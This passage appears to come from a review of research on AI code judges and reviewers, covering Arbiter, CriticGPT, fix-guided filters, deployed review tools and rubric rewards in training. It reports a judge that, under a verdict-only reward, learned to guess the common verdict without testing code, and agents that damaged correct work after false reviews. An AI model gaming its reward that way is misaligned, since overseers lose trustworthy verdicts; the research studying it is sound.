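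Coding agents often act on a review without a person checking it first. In *CIVER*, Song, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave an agent reviews of its work on 121 software issues. It resolved 61% of the issues without a review, 93% with accurate reviews and only 53% with false ones. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a harder test in which agents were falsely told that their correct, finished work had caused a later failure. They damaged the work in up to 60% of runs. The agents could not check this claim, whereas a reviewer's claim about a short function is usually easy to test.

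### Can example results or the filter prevent false rejections?

Many requirements include examples, such as a function call and the value it should return. Farrag ran each program on these examples and added the results to the longest prompt. For each example, the judge saw the returned value, the expected value and whether they matched. False rejections fell by only 1.5 points, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.7. With adjudicated labels, they fell by 0.4 points, which could be due to chance.

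The effect is probably small because the judges' objections often concern inputs that the examples don't cover, such as negative numbers, repeated values or very large integers.

The fix-guided filter helped more, but less than in Jin and Chen's original study, where it removed more than half of the wrong rejections on every benchmark. The newer judges wrongly rejected audited Python programs 195 times, and the filter reversed 62 of these rejections (32%).

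Many of the rejections that remained were right. In 82 of them, the proposed fix and the "correct" program gave different outputs on a generated input. Farrag compared those outputs with the requirement and found that the fix's output matched it in 57 cases and the original program's in two. When programs known to be defective are excluded, the filter reversed 30 of 58 false rejections.

The filter also worked without hidden tests. When Farrag replaced them with the examples printed in the requirement, the false rejection rate after filtering was 8.5% instead of 8.6%. Jin and Chen's filter had in effect already worked without tests on MBPP, because the released checks never ran and only the generated inputs could distinguish a program from its fix. However, the filter turned 19 correct rejections of buggy programs into acceptances when the checks didn't run, compared with 11 when the hidden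 tests ran.

Both studies used short, self-contained functions, and the filter may help less with larger changes. Song and colleagues tested a baseline modelled on it on reviews of real pull requests, which are changes a developer proposes to a project. False comments fell from 2.14 to 1.92 per pull request, but the share of valid comments it kept also fell, from 58% to 54%. Asking another model to check the comments reduced false ones by the same amount. A project's existing tests may not cover the behaviour that a pull request adds, and the two versions are harder to compare when the code depends on a database or other parts of the system.

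## Does running the code make a judge more trustworthy?

The fix-guided filter caught some false rejections by running two versions of a program. A judge can also run code during its review to search for an input that makes the program fail. Anyone can replay a failing input, so they don't have to trust the judge as they would with an opinion.

One failing input proves a program wrong, provided the task allows that input and the expected result is right. But a judge that finds no failing input hasn't proved the program correct, because a program can pass a million inputs and fail on the next.

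### How Arbiter reviews a program

In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, to review programs written for contests. The resulting judge, called Arbiter, reads the problem and one program, and can run Python or shell commands up to 30 times. It can't see the official tests or a reference solution. It then submits a verdict, a written diagnosis and a generator, a short Python program that prints an input on which the reviewed program should fail.

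Arbiter submits a generator because a failing input can be very large. One program in the test set passed the official tests and solved its problem correctly, but then ran an unnecessary loop. The number of iterations was the square of the number of cows in the largest group of identical cows. Arbiter tried thousands of small random cases without getting a wrong answer, then found the loop. Its four-line generator put all 200,000 cows in one group, so the loop had to run 40 billion times and the program exceeded the time limit.

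After the review, a separate system runs the generator, checks that the input follows the problem's rules, and tests the program on it against a reference solution. Arbiter never sees the outcome. During training, it determines most of the reward for a faulty program:

| Result on a faulty program | Reward |
|---|---|
| Arbiter rejects the program | 0.05 |
| The generator runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
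| The input breaks the program | 0.75 |
| Arbiter names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

Accepting a correct program earns 1.00. The diagnosis earns nothing for being accurate.

### Why rewarding only the verdict failed

Deng and colleagues also tried a reward that depended only on whether the verdict was right. Of the 20,000 training programs, 85% were faulty, so a judge could earn 85% of the maximum by rejecting everything. The reward rose during training, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per review fell from 4.9 to below one. The model had apparently learned to guess the more common verdict instead of testing the code.

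With the full reward, rejecting every program without supplying a generator would earn only about 0.04 on average (0.85 × 0.05). But acceptances can't require the same evidence, because no input proves a program correct. If Arbiter has searched and found only legal inputs that the program handles, accepting has a higher expected reward than rejecting once the program has about a one-in-five chance of being correct.

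Subtracting 0.5 for each false acceptance made Arbiter more cautious. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that it accepted fell from 77% to 63%. Deng and colleagues left this penalty out of the final version.

### How much did running code help?

The researchers built USACO-Judge to test verdicts, using 39 problems from the 2026 contests of the USA Computing Olympiad. It has 900 programs by five models and five human competitors, and two-thirds of the programs are faulty. The search for failing inputs also covered 1,525 faulty programs from another collection, UOJ-Bench. Most of those had passed the standard tests before a user found an input that broke them.

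| Judge | Could run code? | Correct verdicts, USACO-Judge | Faulty programs broken, both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | No | 65.1% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Yes | 71.4% | 40.6% |
| Arbiter | Yes | 87.4% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | No | 70.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | Yes | 83.2% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6T) | No | 85.2% | 51.9% |
| GLM-5.2 (753B) | No | 84.7% | 66.3% |
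| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 86.1% | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | No | 91.9% | 81.5% |

Qwen and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both did much better when they could run code. Much of the improvement in their verdicts came from fewer false rejections. On the hard problems, Qwen accepted 25% of the correct programs without tools and 61% with them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 51% to 86%. Running a program can show the model that a bug it suspected isn't there.

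Training raised Qwen's figure only a little further, to 67%, so Arbiter still rejected a third of the correct programs on hard problems. However, it accepted only about 7% of the faulty ones.

Running code also doesn't make up for every difference between models. Without running any code, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 broke more programs than Arbiter did, and Deng and colleagues didn't test them with tools. The models in *Can Language Models Falsify?* (2025) had much more trouble finding failing inputs. The best could solve nearly half of the problems but were far worse at breaking subtly wrong solutions, even when they could run code. Arbiter's main advantage over the strongest models is price. Its output costs about half a cent per review, compared with 29 cents for GPT-5.5 and $1.13 for Claude Opus 4.8.

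### Does a diagnosis or a failing input help more with repair?

Deng and colleagues then tested which parts of Arbiter's feedback help a model repair its code. Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B each revised eight starting programs per problem, up to eight times. All conditions used the same starting programs and differed only in the feedback. The table gives the average score out of 100 for the best revision.

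| Feedback | Qwen: easy | Medium | Hard | GPT-OSS: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting programs | 69.5 | 52.4 | 9.5 | 73.8 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| None | 93.6 | 59.8 | 16.6 | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 98.1 | 64.7 | 17.4 | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and generator | 92.5 | 65.9 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 100.0 | 69.0 | 20.1 | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
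| All three from Arbiter | 95.8 | 67.7 | 19.3 | 96.0 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

The researchers also scored a version of the test that allowed the model only one revision, which brings the total to 12 comparisons. The diagnosis scored higher than the generator in ten of them, by 3.3 to 6.7 points on the hard problems. Adding the generator to the diagnosis raised the score in three, by at most 1.6 points, and lowered it in nine. Each level of difficulty has only 9 or 12 problems, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

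Arbiter wrote its diagnosis after running the code and could describe what the search had found, so this result doesn't mean that an opinion is more useful than evidence. The generator condition gave the solver only the source code of a program that prints an input. The solver would have had to work out the input and the correct output before it could start looking for the bug. No condition used a diagnosis written without running code, so the experiment can't show how much the search improved the diagnosis.

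Arbiter's verdict was also useful for deciding when to stop revising. Without feedback, Qwen's best revision of the easy programs scored 93.6, but its eighth scored only 52.4, well below the starting programs. When Qwen had Arbiter's diagnosis and submitted the first version that Arbiter accepted, it scored 95.6.

The largest demonstration used the six problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), which allows 50 submissions per problem. With Arbiter's feedback, GPT-OSS-120B's expected score rose from 240.5 to 385.5 out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.1. With feedback from the official judge, the score reached 334.6.

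The two methods had the same submission limit but used different amounts of computation. The method that relied on the official judge used one submission for each result, so it started only ten programs per problem and submitted each up to five times. Arbiter's reviews did not count as submissions under the contest rules, so the method that used them could start 50 programs for each part it had to solve and revise them before submitting. Some of that method's lead may come from the extra attempts.

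### Does a working input prove the diagnosis?

A judge can find an input that makes a program fail and still misdiagnose the bug. For example, it could submit `gcd(35, 21)`, which breaks the faulty program, but wrongly identify the stopping case as the cause.

To measure how often this happens, three competitive programmers checked 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses of programs by GPT-OSS-120B. Working independently, they agreed on every label: 332 diagnoses were correct, 65 were incorrect and 3 were too vague to help. Of the correct diagnoses, 169 were of programs that had passed the official tests, and 163 identified a real bug.

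Of those 163, 82.2% located the cause in the code and 54.0% also suggested a fix. One traced the error to the program overwriting a value before reading it, and suggested reading it first. The least useful diagnoses reported only a symptom. In one, Arbiter noted that a program gave two positions a probability of 3/4 each, which adds up to more than 1, but could only guess why.

More than half of the incorrect diagnoses (37 of 65) were claims of a bug in a program that had full marks, with no input that confirmed the bug. Another 21 described how a program would behave when run, although the program didn't compile.

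When Arbiter supplied an input for a program that compiled, the input worked for 71.6% of the correct diagnoses and 10.3% of the others. A working input is therefore good evidence for a diagnosis, but not proof. An input that fails doesn't refute the diagnosis, because this happened with more than a quarter of the correct ones.

### When nobody has a reference solution

This approach suits contest problems because they have exact rules for inputs and a trusted solution to compare with, which a reviewer of new software usually lacks.

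One way around this is to compare the outputs of several programs. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find inputs on which two programs give different outputs. They then ran all the candidate programs on these inputs and selected the one whose outputs most often matched the majority. With 64 candidates per problem, this method chose a correct program for 74.5% of olympiad problems, compared with 70.2% using randomly generated inputs and 62.8% when choosing a program at random.

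A disagreement between programs shows that at least one is wrong, but not which one. In one problem, a player repeatedly removes adjacent pairs of numbers and scores the difference between them. On an input of seven numbers, two programs that had passed the official tests printed 159 and 167. Someone had to work through the rules to find that the program that printed 167 had ignored which numbers were adjacent. Most of the programs could also share the same mistake, so the majority answer could be wrong.

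The other option is to have a model write the expected results as well as the inputs. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 real software issues. They then ran the tests on about 82,600 patches (proposed code changes) and compared the results with those of the official tests.

| Agent that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
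|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

The best agent reproduced the issue and judged every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the issues, though this standard is strict because each issue has about 133 patches on average. Still, the table shows the same trade-off between false rejection and false acceptance as for judges that only read code. Although the test runs exactly as written, a model decided which results count as passing.

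Tests can also be too easy to pass. *Veritas* (2026) describes a science task in which one agent's check tested only the program's interface, so it accepted a placeholder that always returned the centre of a plate. A better check placed damage at known points on the plate and rejected the placeholder.

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured how much test results help a model review code. Six models reviewed patches written by GPT-5.4. Using an organised but unchecked summary of the evidence, GPT-4.1, one of the six, caught 69% of the faulty patches but wrongly rejected 62% of the correct ones. With official test results, it judged all 122 patches correctly. The same tests had defined the right answers, so GPT-4.1 mostly had to read the result. Smaller models sometimes got even that wrong, writing that the tests had failed when the evidence showed they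 had passed.

A new issue wouldn't have official tests, so Guo and colleagues also used tests written by a model. They kept a test only if the original code failed it, which suggests that the test checks the missing behaviour. Rejecting a patch because it still failed the test was right 82% of the time, but accepting one because it passed was right only 30% of the time.

These figures are less informative than they look, because about 70% of the patches that changed any code were faulty. A failed test therefore made a fault only somewhat more likely, and a passed test gave almost no information. Both figures also come from few cases, because automatic checks decided only about 21 of those patches. A small model judged the rest, and the whole system wrongly rejected 66% of the correct patches.

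One of the patches shows how a test can miss a fault. It was meant to make a database query in the web framework Django reject any value other than `True` or `False`. The new code checked whether the value was `in (True, False)`, which looks right, but Python treats 1 as equal to `True`, so the query still accepted 1. The agent had added its own test, but the patch still failed the official test.

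### What is left to judgement

Running a program can't show what it was supposed to do. One issue in SWEPatchTest was a request for a setting in the web server Caddy to accept several network addresses. The official tests checked the order of the addresses, but GPT-5.6 Sol's test didn't. Sol's test also required an error when the list was empty, which the official tests didn't require. It therefore accepted one patch that the official tests rejected and rejected another that they accepted. The issue mentioned neither the order nor the empty list, so its wording can't show which tests were right.

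A judge can at least report such gaps instead of filling them silently. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) propose that before anyone writes the software, a person approve a list of what it must demonstrate. The list marks unresolved points as questions, such as whether an administrator may read every user's documents. In their experiment, a model working from the specification in a fresh context caught more planted faults than the tests written by the model that built the software. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification, though it occasionally expected the wrong result.

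Design and readability are harder to turn into a test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 patches by models from 2024 and 2025. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how strictly they judged human work. Some of these patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The maintainers' judgments aren't a fixed standard either, since they accepted only 68% of a sample of human-written patches that the projects had merged.

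Correctness is also a poor guide to how well code is written. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, cites a study of C# programs in which correctness and structural quality correlated at only 0.075. In another study it cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. An older statistical model built to measure readability reached 0.31 for Java.

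## Do model-written critiques help people review code?

People still have to review code for what tests can't settle. Their judgement also shapes models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a reward model that learns to predict people's ratings of outputs. If the raters miss a bug, training rewards the code that contains it.

Raters miss errors, so OpenAI built a critic called CriticGPT to help them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes using it to look for problems in ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique at hand. In 24% of these cases, that person confirmed a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only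 6% got a similarly low rating. The gap exaggerates the critique's effect, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

People are also paying less attention to each line of code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked reviews in the open-source repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving only 36% as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024 on changes made with AI, and 46% as many on other changes.

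### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

The approach comes from *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), in which Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models directly to write critiques. McAleese and colleagues applied it to code with a GPT-4 model and added training on human rankings. Most of the data came from contractors whom OpenAI pays to rate ChatGPT's answers:

1. A contractor edits code that ChatGPT wrote so that it contains a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They also check that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
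2. The critic writes several critiques of the edited code. Each critique quotes passages from the code and attaches a comment to each passage.
3. The contractor ranks three of these critiques alongside their own description of the bug. They also rate whether each critique caught the bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or complained about trivia.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings, and PPO trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

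The inserted bug gives raters something definite to look for. When the code had no inserted bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unedited code also did much worse in OpenAI's automated tests.

One example shows both the value and the weakness of these comments. The task was to write a function that opens only files inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT quoted that line and pointed out that a similarly named directory would also pass the check. For example, the path `/safedir-old/notes.txt` begins with `/safedir`. But CriticGPT also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the task never mentioned writing.

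### Trading coverage against invented problems

A critique with more comments is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this balance with a search after training. The search forces the critic to begin a quotation, samples four continuations and keeps the best two. It then makes the critic add another quotation to each. After four rounds it has 28 critiques, and it picks the one with the highest score:

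score = reward-model score + length modifier × number of highlights

A highlight is a quoted passage with its comment. Suppose one critique has two highlights and a reward-model score of 1.0, and another has five highlights and a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, which adds 0.1 per highlight, the short critique scores higher, 1.2 to 0.9. With a modifier of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can use the modifier to choose between thorough and cautious critiques without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would produce the best training data. In most of their tests, CriticGPT wrote about four highlights per critique.

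### What CriticGPT caught and what people added

The researchers compared critiques of code containing naturally occurring errors, which earlier raters had found in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors rated the critiques without knowing their source.

| Comparison | How often raters preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or a person | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT or a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT | 62.7% |

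On inserted bugs, raters preferred the model's critique to the person's more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than the paid reviewers, who reported a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. The reviewers wrote fewer comments than the models and sometimes didn't know the library involved. McAleese and colleagues expect that some people could still beat the models.

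People working with CriticGPT started from a list of its comments, which they could keep, edit, delete or add to. They often deleted comments but less often added any. The resulting critiques were more thorough than those people wrote alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained more invented problems and trivial complaints than critiques people wrote alone but fewer than CriticGPT's, so people contributed mainly by removing bad comments.

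Neither test covers the errors raters most need help with. A person had already caught every natural error tested, and the inserted bugs resembled the critic's training data. The experiment with "flawless" answers comes closer because it covers natural errors that a rater had overlooked, but most of those answers weren't code.

In an experiment on hard contest problems, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors decide which of two programs was correct. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide and couldn't run either program. The researchers had sampled many programs to find a correct one for each problem, and they suspect that a single critique used too little computation to expose the subtle bugs in the incorrect ones. Newer models judge contest programs much better, so this result may no longer hold.

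### Where people look after a model has reviewed the code

A ready-made review can also narrow a person's search. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers do 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs with planted problems. They asked each developer to review three programs: one from scratch, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a review that listed every planted problem. They told the developers that a model had written this last review.

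| | No review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Average time | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4 found 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers who read its reviews found few others. They kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 reported, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Even a complete and correct review saved no time, because developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. The differences in time and confidence could be due to chance because each group had only 24 reviews.

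Tufano and colleagues recommend that people review the code themselves before they read the model's comments. This won't save time, but it keeps the comments from influencing where reviewers look.

A later benchmark suggests how many bugs separate human and model reviews could catch between them. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 bugs from open-source projects and had models review the changes that introduced them. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the project accepted the change and missed the other half. In its top five comments, Claude Opus 5 identified 79.6% of the bugs people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, identified 47.7% overall.

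People found 50% of the bugs and Opus 5 found 64.2% of the rest, so together they would have caught 82.1%. This total assumes that people would still find everything they had found alone, which is doubtful if they read the model's comments first. The 50% results from how Yang and colleagues built the benchmark, so it doesn't measure human skill. People did relatively better on maintainability problems, and models on severe bugs. The models' results fell by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because finding those bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

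### Why deployed reviewers favour precision

That benchmark counts the known bugs a model finds but not its false alarms, and a developer has to read both. Companies that deploy model reviewers therefore often accept more missed problems to get fewer false alarms.

Meta has given its Code Quality Score system to more than 5,000 engineers. One Llama model lists possible problems in a code change, and a judge model scores each from 0 to 10. The system then discards comments that score too low or break hand-written rules.

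Meta trained the judge on developers' reactions. According to *A Note on Code Quality Score*, developers were reluctant to compare two reviews but willing to criticise one. In a trial covering about 1,500 code changes, they gave each reported problem a thumbs up or down and wrote a comment on it. Another model removed the poor comments and rewrote the rest, and the judge learned to imitate the rewritten comments. Meta then used preferences based on the judge's scores to further train the model that lists problems. But the judge remained weak. On 200 reviews, half of them with a thumbs up, it matched the developers' votes 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the untrained model.

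The judge and the rules together raised precision from 13.48% to 78.20% but cut recall from 9.25% to 1.20%. The table applies these rates to code with 1,000 real problems. Its estimate of the time saved is based on an assumed 5 minutes to check each comment and another 10 wasted on each false alarm.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Real problems reported | 93 | 12 |
| False alarms | 594 | 3 |
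| False alarms per real problem | 6.4 | 0.3 |
| Net time saved if each real problem costs 1 hour later | −64 hours | 10 hours |
| Net time saved if each real problem costs 8 hours later | 584 hours | 94 hours |

The count of false alarms may be too high because Meta's test set contains only problems that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and engineers confirmed. Reporting a valid problem that all three models missed counts as a false alarm.

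The time estimates follow a formula from OpenAI's account of its own code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh each comment by

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Under this formula, a correct comment can still do harm. For example, a comment about a typo in a private notebook may take more time to read than it saves.

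When each real problem would do serious harm, the unfiltered reviewer does much better in the table, but only if developers keep reading despite six false alarms for every real problem. OpenAI favours precision because it expects developers to stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues argue that people bypass a slow or noisy check, so it protects nothing. During training, when checks are automatic and no developer has to read the false alarms, they prioritise catching more errors instead.

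Giving a model better evidence can improve both its precision and its recall. When GPT-5 could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the changed lines.

### How many comments do developers accept?

Developers' responses are another measure of usefulness, but researchers define acceptance differently. Sun, Kuang and colleagues checked whether later edits addressed comments from four GitHub review tools and from humans in the same projects (*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, 2025). Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues took 54,713 comments by three coding agents and counted how often somebody marked the comment thread as resolved (*Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, 2026).

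| Reviewer | What counts as acceptance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Four GitHub tools (Sun and colleagues) | A later edit addresses the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% |
| People in the same projects (Sun and colleagues) | A later edit addresses the comment | 60% |
| OpenAI's reviewer, used internally (Trębacz and colleagues) | The author changes the code | 52.7% |
| Codex (Cynthia and colleagues) | Somebody marks the thread resolved | 54.8% |
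| Cursor (Cynthia and colleagues) | Somebody marks the thread resolved | 67.2% |
| Copilot (Cynthia and colleagues) | Somebody marks the thread resolved | 72.9% |
| Meta's Code Quality Score | A thumbs up, among those who voted | about 60% |

The low rates at the top come from older tools, most of which used OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. The high rates at the bottom are easier to reach because a developer can close a thread without changing anything. Developers at the company Beko resolved 73.8% of automated comments, but *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a thread doesn't establish that anyone repaired the fault.

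An unresolved thread doesn't mean that the developer rejected the comment either. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved threads in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment. In 112, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the suggestion was wrong. In another 12, the agent had overlooked an existing fix. In one of these, the agent warned about an input that the program already handled four lines earlier.

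Comments with a ready-made code change were the most likely to succeed in that study, while long comments did worse. Sun and colleagues found that tools commenting on particular blocks of changed lines had 6.5% to 19.2% of their comments addressed, compared with 0.9% to 4.2% for tools commenting on whole files. Exact locations may help people act on comments, but the tools also differed in their prompts and in how much of the project they read. People may also accept a ready-made change because it takes one click, whether or not it matters.

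At OpenAI, 46% of review comments on changes written entirely by Codex led to an edit, slightly less than the 53% on changes written by people. The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. In a separate test on known problems, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the problems in Codex's code than in people's.

None of these rates includes bugs a reviewer missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

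### Does the form of feedback matter to students?

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* reports a more controlled comparison among students on an online web-development course. For each student and assignment, the system randomly chose a type of feedback, which GPT-4o then wrote. All students also saw the errors from failed tests.

| Feedback from the model | Assignments solved | Time to solve | Attempts |
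|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1% | – | – |
| General: up to three problems, with fixes | 98.7% | 11% less | 16% fewer |
| Single issue: one problem, with a fix | 98.5% | 19% less | 9% fewer |
| Diagnostic: up to three problems, their locations and effects, without fixes | 99.2% | 18% less | 18% fewer |

Solution rates were very similar with and without the model's feedback because students nearly always succeeded without it, which left at most 1.9 percentage points to gain. The feedback made students faster on assignments they solved within half an hour. The figures for time and attempts exclude all other assignments.

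The best form of feedback depended on how well GPT-4o's training data covered the material. For older technologies, feedback on a single issue saved the most time. For technologies released after the training data ended, only the diagnosis clearly saved time. Students marked 31 pieces of feedback as poor, and *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* attributes 12 of these complaints to fixes meant for an older version of the technology. A diagnosis alone can't suggest an outdated fix, though it can still misidentify the problem.

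## Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Several experiments have found that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy. Accuracy matters because the judge's mistakes change the policy along with its correct decisions. Developers can ignore a review comment they think is wrong, but in reinforcement learning nobody filters out the judge's bad verdicts. The result also depends on how clearly the judge separates one output from another, and whether it stays accurate as training changes what the policy writes.

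### How verdicts become rewards

Many questions have no test suite, so developers have a judge check each answer against a rubric. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe the usual method. Each rubric item has a weight, which is negative if the item describes a fault. The judge marks every item true or false, and the reward is

r = (sum of the weights of all items marked true) / (sum of the positive weights)

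Suppose the rubric for a question about iron tablets has three items: the answer names the common side effects (5), says when to see a doctor (3), and recommends a dangerous dose (−4). An answer that names the side effects but recommends a dangerous dose scores (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

GRPO then compares answers to the same question. Suppose the policy writes eight answers, and the judge gives six of them 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The advantages are +0.47 for each of the six, −0.28 for the seventh and −2.56 for the last. Of the 28 possible pairs of answers, 15 (54%) have the same score. If one of the six is much better than the others, the policy learns nothing from the difference.

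True-or-false items make ties likely because three of them allow at most eight different rewards. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, 26% to 38% of pairs tied when the judge wrote a critique and then a true-or-false verdict on each item.

A reward model's accuracy is usually measured by how often it puts two outputs in the right order, regardless of how far apart their scores are. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), Razin, Wang and colleagues proved that small differences in score can make training very slow. The minimum time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows in proportion to 1/v^(1/3), where v is the variance of the reward model's scores across the policy's outputs. For example, reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long.

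They also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy arbitrarily more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate adjustable score for every possible output, but experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the conclusion. A judge can also give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's, so the best judge for one policy may be a bad choice for another. GRPO enlarges small score differences by dividing by the standard deviation, but this doesn't help when the scores are exactly equal.

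### Do finer scores train better policies?

Zhang and colleagues tested this by changing how the judge reported its decisions. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical questions and, separately, on scientific ones. During training, the judge was either Qwen2.5-3B or the larger GPT-OSS-20B. An even larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded the trained policies on two test sets in each domain, which gives 16 comparisons for each change. The table shows how often the changed format produced the best policy, including ties.

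| Change to the judge | Qwen2.5-3B as judge | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from 0 to 10 instead of true or false | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 10 of 16 |
| Verdict before critique, compared with critique first and no critique | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 12 of 16 |
| All rubric items in one call instead of one call per item | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 16 |

The researchers measured the judges' accuracy by comparing their decisions with labels from three stronger models: GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Scoring from 0 to 10 made GPT-OSS-20B less accurate in all four settings, yet the policies trained on its scores did better on seven of eight tests. The same scale made Qwen2.5-3B more accurate in three of four settings, but its policies did better on only three of eight tests.

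Accuracy is measured differently for the two formats, so this result is less of a paradox than it looks. A score that is one point off counts as 90% right, but a wrong true-or-false verdict gets no partial credit. The gains were also small. The largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a test with a maximum of 1, and many were no bigger than the variation between repeated runs. If the format made no difference, a given format would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time, and these comparisons weren't independent, since each trained policy was evaluated on two tests.

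The finer scores reduced ties in all eight settings, which may explain some of the advantage. But another result suggests the effect of ties is limited. When GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's answers to medical questions without writing critiques, 69% of pairs tied and 39% of groups had no differences at all. When it wrote a critique first, the figures fell to 35% and 6%. The two policies still scored almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.261 on one test and 0.323 and 0.321 on the other.

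The advantage of writing the verdict first seems to contradict the hardware reviews, where reasoning first made judges much more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write a mistaken critique and then base its verdict on it. The tasks also differ, since many rubric items only require checking whether an answer mentions something. For these, a short justification before the verdict may add little and sometimes mislead the judge.

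When the judge checked all the rubric items in one call, its accuracy dropped in seven of eight settings, and the policies trained with it did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. The smaller judge also became more lenient, especially on items near the start and middle of the rubric. For one policy, the share of tied pairs on scientific questions rose from 26% to 64%.

A check with Qwen2.5-7B as both policy and judge gave similar but mixed results. Scores from 0 to 10 did best on three of four tests. Writing the verdict before the critique also helped on three, but on the other it lowered the result from 0.533 to 0.498. All these models are small by current standards, and no person checked the labels. GPT-OSS-120B supplied some of the labels and graded the policies, so "better" here partly means "closer to GPT-OSS-120B's judgments".

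### The same kind of judge as an adviser

A judge can also improve answers without training. Zhang and colleagues had a judge read an answer and its rubric, then choose one to three general hints from a list of eight, such as checking the facts or addressing every part of the question. In a separate call, the judge turned these hints into concrete feedback without seeing the rubric, and the policy revised its answer once.

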